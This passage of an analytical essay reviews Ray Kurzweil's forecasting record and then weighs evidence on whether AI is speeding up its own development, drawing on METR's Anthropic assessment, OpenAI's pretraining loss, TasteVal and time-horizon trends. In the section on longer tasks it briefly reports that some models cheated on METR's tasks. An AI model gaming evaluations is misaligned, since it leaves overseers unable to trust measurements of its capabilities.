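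The shortfall is even more serious for his prediction of the Singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year at that price, each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. Reaching that price from the 16-bit figure for late 2025 would take 40 doublings, or one every six months until 2045. At one every 1.7 years, it would take until the 2090s. Kurzweil's original calculation therefore no longer supports 2045, though change could become too fast for people to follow with much less computing.

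### Who does the scoring?

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they were only a few years from coming true. He and his admirers often quote the 86 percent success rate that combines these two groups. He rated 17 as partially correct and three as wrong.

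Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organized an independent test of Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* describes the method. Nine volunteers made 531 ratings, taking the statements in random order so that nobody could pick out the famous hits or misses. Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers to read vague words as someone in 1999 would have and to give no benefit of the doubt. Trivial predictions counted as true if they were accurate. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, followed similar instructions.

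In 2020 Armstrong recruited new judges through *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. This time 34 people made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements.

| Judges | Target year | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
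| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems right for the ten-year predictions, many of which were quite specific. The twenty-year predictions, for 2019, were much worse, and about half of their ratings were the lowest possible.

The percentages depend heavily on the judges and on how they count predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that drivers would use intelligent roads mainly for long-distance travel, while most local roads would remain conventional. Armstrong counts this as two statements, so Kurzweil gets one right even though the interesting one is wrong.

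A success rate also means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, credits the economist Bryan Caplan with 100 percent accuracy. Caplan achieved this mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones, whereas Kurzweil took much larger risks.

### Predictions that are hard to fail

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that many of Kurzweil's predictions have enough loopholes that they can hardly fail. In 2005, for instance, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothing. Taken literally, this was false, but if it meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, such devices were already on sale when he spoke.

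Kurzweil often defends his record with this kind of loose reading. He predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to sleeves as examples. He also argued that three-dimensional chips were common in 2009 because manufacturers used vertical stacking in image sensors and some other parts. Yet his own review cites a forecast that the main type of stacked chip would make up only 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

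Rennie also questioned how original the successful predictions were. Kurzweil's 1990 book is famous for predicting that people would use portable computers to reach worldwide networks of information. But in 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and could also buy train tickets.

Kurzweil objected that critics had picked out a handful of misses and ignored well over 100 successes. This was a reasonable complaint about some critics, but not about Armstrong's tests, which covered the whole list. Rennie's charge also does not apply to everything Kurzweil predicted. His forecast that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998 could easily have failed, and his forecasts of computing power did fail.

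### Better on software than on daily life

A reader commenting on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but was much more accurate about software. The individual predictions mostly fit this pattern.

| Field | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Three-dimensional chips common by 2009 | Rare then, now standard in flash memory |
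| Hardware | Carbon nanotube circuits common by 2019 | Chips are still silicon |
| Software | Computer beats the world chess champion by 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
| Software | Translation of phone calls common by 2009 | First popular apps in late 2009, wide use years later |
| Software | Massively parallel neural networks in wide use by 2019 | Correct |
| Everyday use | Strong encryption, but databases that store people's every move, by 2019 | Correct |
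| Everyday use | Virtual-reality glasses and contact lenses the main way to communicate by 2019 | People still use ordinary screens |
| Everyday use | Relationships with automated companions by 2019 | Uncommon then, widespread by the mid-2020s |
| Medicine | Sharp reduction in cancer by 2009 | US death rate fell about 14 percent in ten years |

Five of Kurzweil's statements received a rating of completely false from every 2019 judge who rated them. These came from his predictions about virtual reality and about artificial environments that people could touch and feel. Progress in computing was not enough to make the necessary devices comfortable, cheap or attractive to most people.

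Demand can also change suddenly without any new invention. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote. Neither prediction was true that year, but the pandemic made both true for part of 2020.

No single correction to Kurzweil's dates fits the record. The chess forecast was on time, translation was roughly a decade late, and nanotube chips are not close to replacing silicon. Some readers have suggested that he is usually right but about ten years early. Others think that events take twice as long as he expects, which would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2059.

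Kurzweil's boldest short-term forecast is now in medicine. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he expects "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, after which medicine would add at least one year of healthy life for every year that passes. He reasons that AI can search millions of possible treatments and simulate biological processes much faster than laboratories can test them.

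But most treatments aimed at aging are still in cell studies, animal trials or early human research, and a promising drug that is found faster still takes years to test in people. American life expectancy rose by about 30 years over the twentieth century, or 0.3 years per year, and was about 79 in both 2014 and 2024. It is very unlikely to be rising by a full year every year by 2032.

### The bet on 2029

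Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI began as a forecast about the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass as human in a text conversation. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would pass around 2020, and he later moved the date to 2029, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. He has kept the 2029 date since 1999. He recalls that several hundred experts discussed the prediction at a Stanford conference soon afterward, and that most expected it to take a century to come true.

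In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000 that no computer would pass by the end of 2029. The winner's chosen charity gets the money. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours on each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer then has to pass in two ways:

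- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

Under the ranking rule, even a computer that the judges could not tell from the people would have only an even chance of passing, or slightly better because of ties. Other rules make the test easier, since the computer may invent a life story and may make more than one attempt before the deadline.

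Short Turing tests are much easier to pass. In 2014 the organizers of a contest declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, but Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that Kurzweil did not claim the money. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides far better evidence. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers had instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, an older model given no such instruction, only 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

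This does not settle the bet, because each of Kapor's judges has two hours with every candidate. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) reports that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed. Kurzweil told TWiT that he had expected about five years of such argument, ending in 2029 with general agreement that machines can pass. He also said that a computer now has to hide some of its abilities to pass, because a candidate that answers every question expertly in seconds is obviously not human.

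Kurzweil now cares more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can do what an expert in every field can do. In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that he still expected AGI by 2029 and still expected people to merge with AI and become a million times more intelligent by 2045. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he described AI as a human creation that expands who we are, and said this expansion would be exponential.

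By December 2026, AI was far ahead of most experts in some fields and still unreliable in others. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists criticized AI companies in "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026) for treating famous mathematical problems as a benchmark, but accepted that AI can now solve major ones. AI systems also often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on a wider range of work, using real freelance projects. The best system matched or beat a human professional on 2.5 percent of projects when Mazeika et al. introduced the index in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its newest general model in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026).

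At that pace, AI could plausibly match experts in most computer-based work by 2029. But if "every field" includes surgery and carpentry, Kurzweil's forecast also depends on robotics, the part of Moravec's timetable that has fallen furthest behind.

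## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The evidence for the rest of the industry is weaker. OpenAI's recent gains may come largely from delayed human work, and Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress.

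### Why a steeper curve is not enough

AI can write most of a company's code without making the company's models improve faster, because other research steps may still take as long as before. Models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as more money, chips or staff. Evidence for Kurzweil's feedback claim would have to show that progress is faster than growth in these inputs can explain, and that AI's contribution accounts for the difference.

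*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar test in Anthropic's safety policy. The company counts its progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the change.

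Human inventions can also speed up AI progress. In 2024 developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they reply. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on problems and receives rewards for good answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around then on three of four measures. The fourth, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code, fits a single straight line. AI systems were still too weak in 2024 to do much research, so capabilities can accelerate without any feedback from AI.

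### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

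Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index tracks progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score grew 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

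*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, these numbers mean Anthropic, without AI's contribution, would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

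Outsiders can't check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that definition. The interval around the 1.9 estimate is too wide to show which of them is right.

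The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did (nostalgebraist, 2024, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments on the forum LessWrong). OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount.

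This fits the public scores well, and it could explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, which should help to separate the two explanations, but readers have to take its conclusion on trust. More time would also help, because a one-time improvement in training steepens the line once, whereas a feedback loop should keep steepening it. One year of data since the change is not enough to show which is happening.

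### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and

loss = the average of −ln p.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and counted by token, a model would have these losses if it always gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

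In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, it fell more in the nine months after February than in the previous three years. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of training, would suggest a slowdown.

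But OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

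If a company delays using new methods in its large models, steady progress can look like a flat line followed by a steep drop in loss. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the second half of 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or by about 0.04 a year on average. OpenAI's record would look much as it does if its methods improved at that constant pace but the company put most of them into large models only in 2026. AI may still have helped with the recent work, but Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that it had not happened yet.

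The data have other weaknesses. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. The text sample is also small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement.

Even a perfect record of loss would cover only part of AI progress. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that when loss stays the same, the capabilities of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download still improve about half as fast as usual.

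Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, so OpenAI's models are not necessarily improving seven times as fast as before. METR tentatively suggests that the measures differ because some models gain more than others from writing longer outputs.

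### Can AI choose better experiments?

Researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill in AI models separately from programming. The model describes an experiment in words, and the same coding agent in every run writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment, and this cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resistant to attacks.

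Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since then.

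The models' final scores relative to the experts' did not accelerate, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. At that rate, scores improve 1.8-fold in a year, while efficiency that doubles every three months grows 16-fold. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. If each further hour of experiments adds less than the last, a model can reach the expert's score in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead.

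Forecasts depend heavily on which trend continues. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better choices of experiments alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They present these results as an illustration because their tasks give quick, clear feedback, which much real research lacks.

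Models have done worse on research that is hard to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for random guessing.

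### Longer tasks and freelance projects

METR's best-known series measures the length of the tasks AI can do. METR researcher David Rein discusses the method in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, this was 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them.

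Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It estimates that time horizons have grown roughly tenfold a year since 2024, compared with threefold before, which shortens the doubling time from about seven and a half months to just over three and a half. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports a similar change but suggests that it may be a one-time effect of reinforcement learning.

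Later models are harder to measure, because some can do nearly all of METR's tasks and others have cheated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including freelance projects in design, architecture and video production. The best score on it rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about 13 months. Progress was uneven, since Anthropic (November 2026) reports a score of only about 21 percent for Opus 5.5, which it released in September.

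These results show that AI has improved on more than artificial tests. But neither the index nor the task-length series shows why models got better, because better training by human researchers would raise the scores just as AI's help would.

### Do programmers work faster?

Randomized trials can show whether AI speeds up the people who use it. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

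In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, programmers from the original trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks on which it would have helped most. Such trials therefore become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

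Both trials took place before the strongest current models existed. More recently, Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. One would expect productivity to rise less than eightfold, since people write more code of little value when coding takes less effort.

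Anthropic employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold, according to Cotra. This figure deserves much less weight than a measurement, because the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

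At the end of November, The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" quoted a different assessment from Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but both statements could be true. If AI research is getting harder, as chip research did, AI could supply much of the extra effort needed just to keep progress steady.

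The table compares the recent pace with the earlier one on each measure.

| Measure | Change | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Yearly fall of 0.022, then 0.156 | 7.1 |
| Efficiency of experiments in TasteVal | Doubling time of 14 months, then 3 | 4.7 |
| METR's task length | Doubling time of 7 months, then 3.5 | 2 |
| Anthropic's capability index | Faster since October 2025 | 1.9 |
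| Final scores in TasteVal | Doubling time of 14.6 months throughout | 1 |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | Steady | 1 |

The two largest numbers are for single ingredients of AI progress, while measures of what finished models can do are improving at most twice as fast as before. This difference matters for the law of accelerating returns, which concerns the pace of progress as a whole.

### Compute, time and human review

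Cotra calculated how much help from AI it might take to double the pace of progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power accounted for between a third and a half of earlier progress and keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double.

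Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental computing matter equally, so if computing stays fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labor. She raises the estimate to about ten times as much because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

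These numbers are rough, but they suggest that computing power is already a serious constraint. If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in researchers' speed has only doubled the pace of progress. She worked backward from METR's finding, so her estimate is not independent evidence that AI has helped this much.

The time experiments take is another limit. According to gw, outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so only three or four can be done in sequence each year. Companies can test many ideas in smaller runs, but some improvements appear only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. He expects this scale dependence to slow self-improvement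 only slightly, given how companies probably measure their progress.

Human review also takes time. Decrypt reported that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to METR's notes, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. If coding takes half of a project's time and review and other human work take the rest, coding ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

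METR nevertheless observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent extra labor from producing any large gain, but he still thinks the shortage could limit progress later. That seems right, because a doubling doesn't show whether each further improvement will add enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of making progress.

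### Who underestimated AI?

In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but even he predicted a top score of only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. The top score had reached 94 percent by September.

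Specialists in measuring AI made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Cotra published forecasts for the year in January, but within weeks she thought those about software were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

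Simple extrapolation would also have underestimated progress. If METR's task length had doubled every seven months from its value for Opus 4.5, it would have reached about six hours when Opus 4.6 appeared. With the faster doubling time of three and a half months, it would have reached about eight hours. The measured value was about 12 hours. One model can be well above a trend by chance, but a forecaster also has to judge which part of the past to extrapolate.

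Todd's results are a good reason to start from a measured trend and to demand strong evidence before predicting a slowdown, but a weaker reason to trust whoever was most optimistic. The forecasts all covered the same 18 months, so one unexpectedly fast period could make nearly all of them too low. Someone who always expects rapid change would have scored well, but the same habit produced Kurzweil's poor results for 2019.
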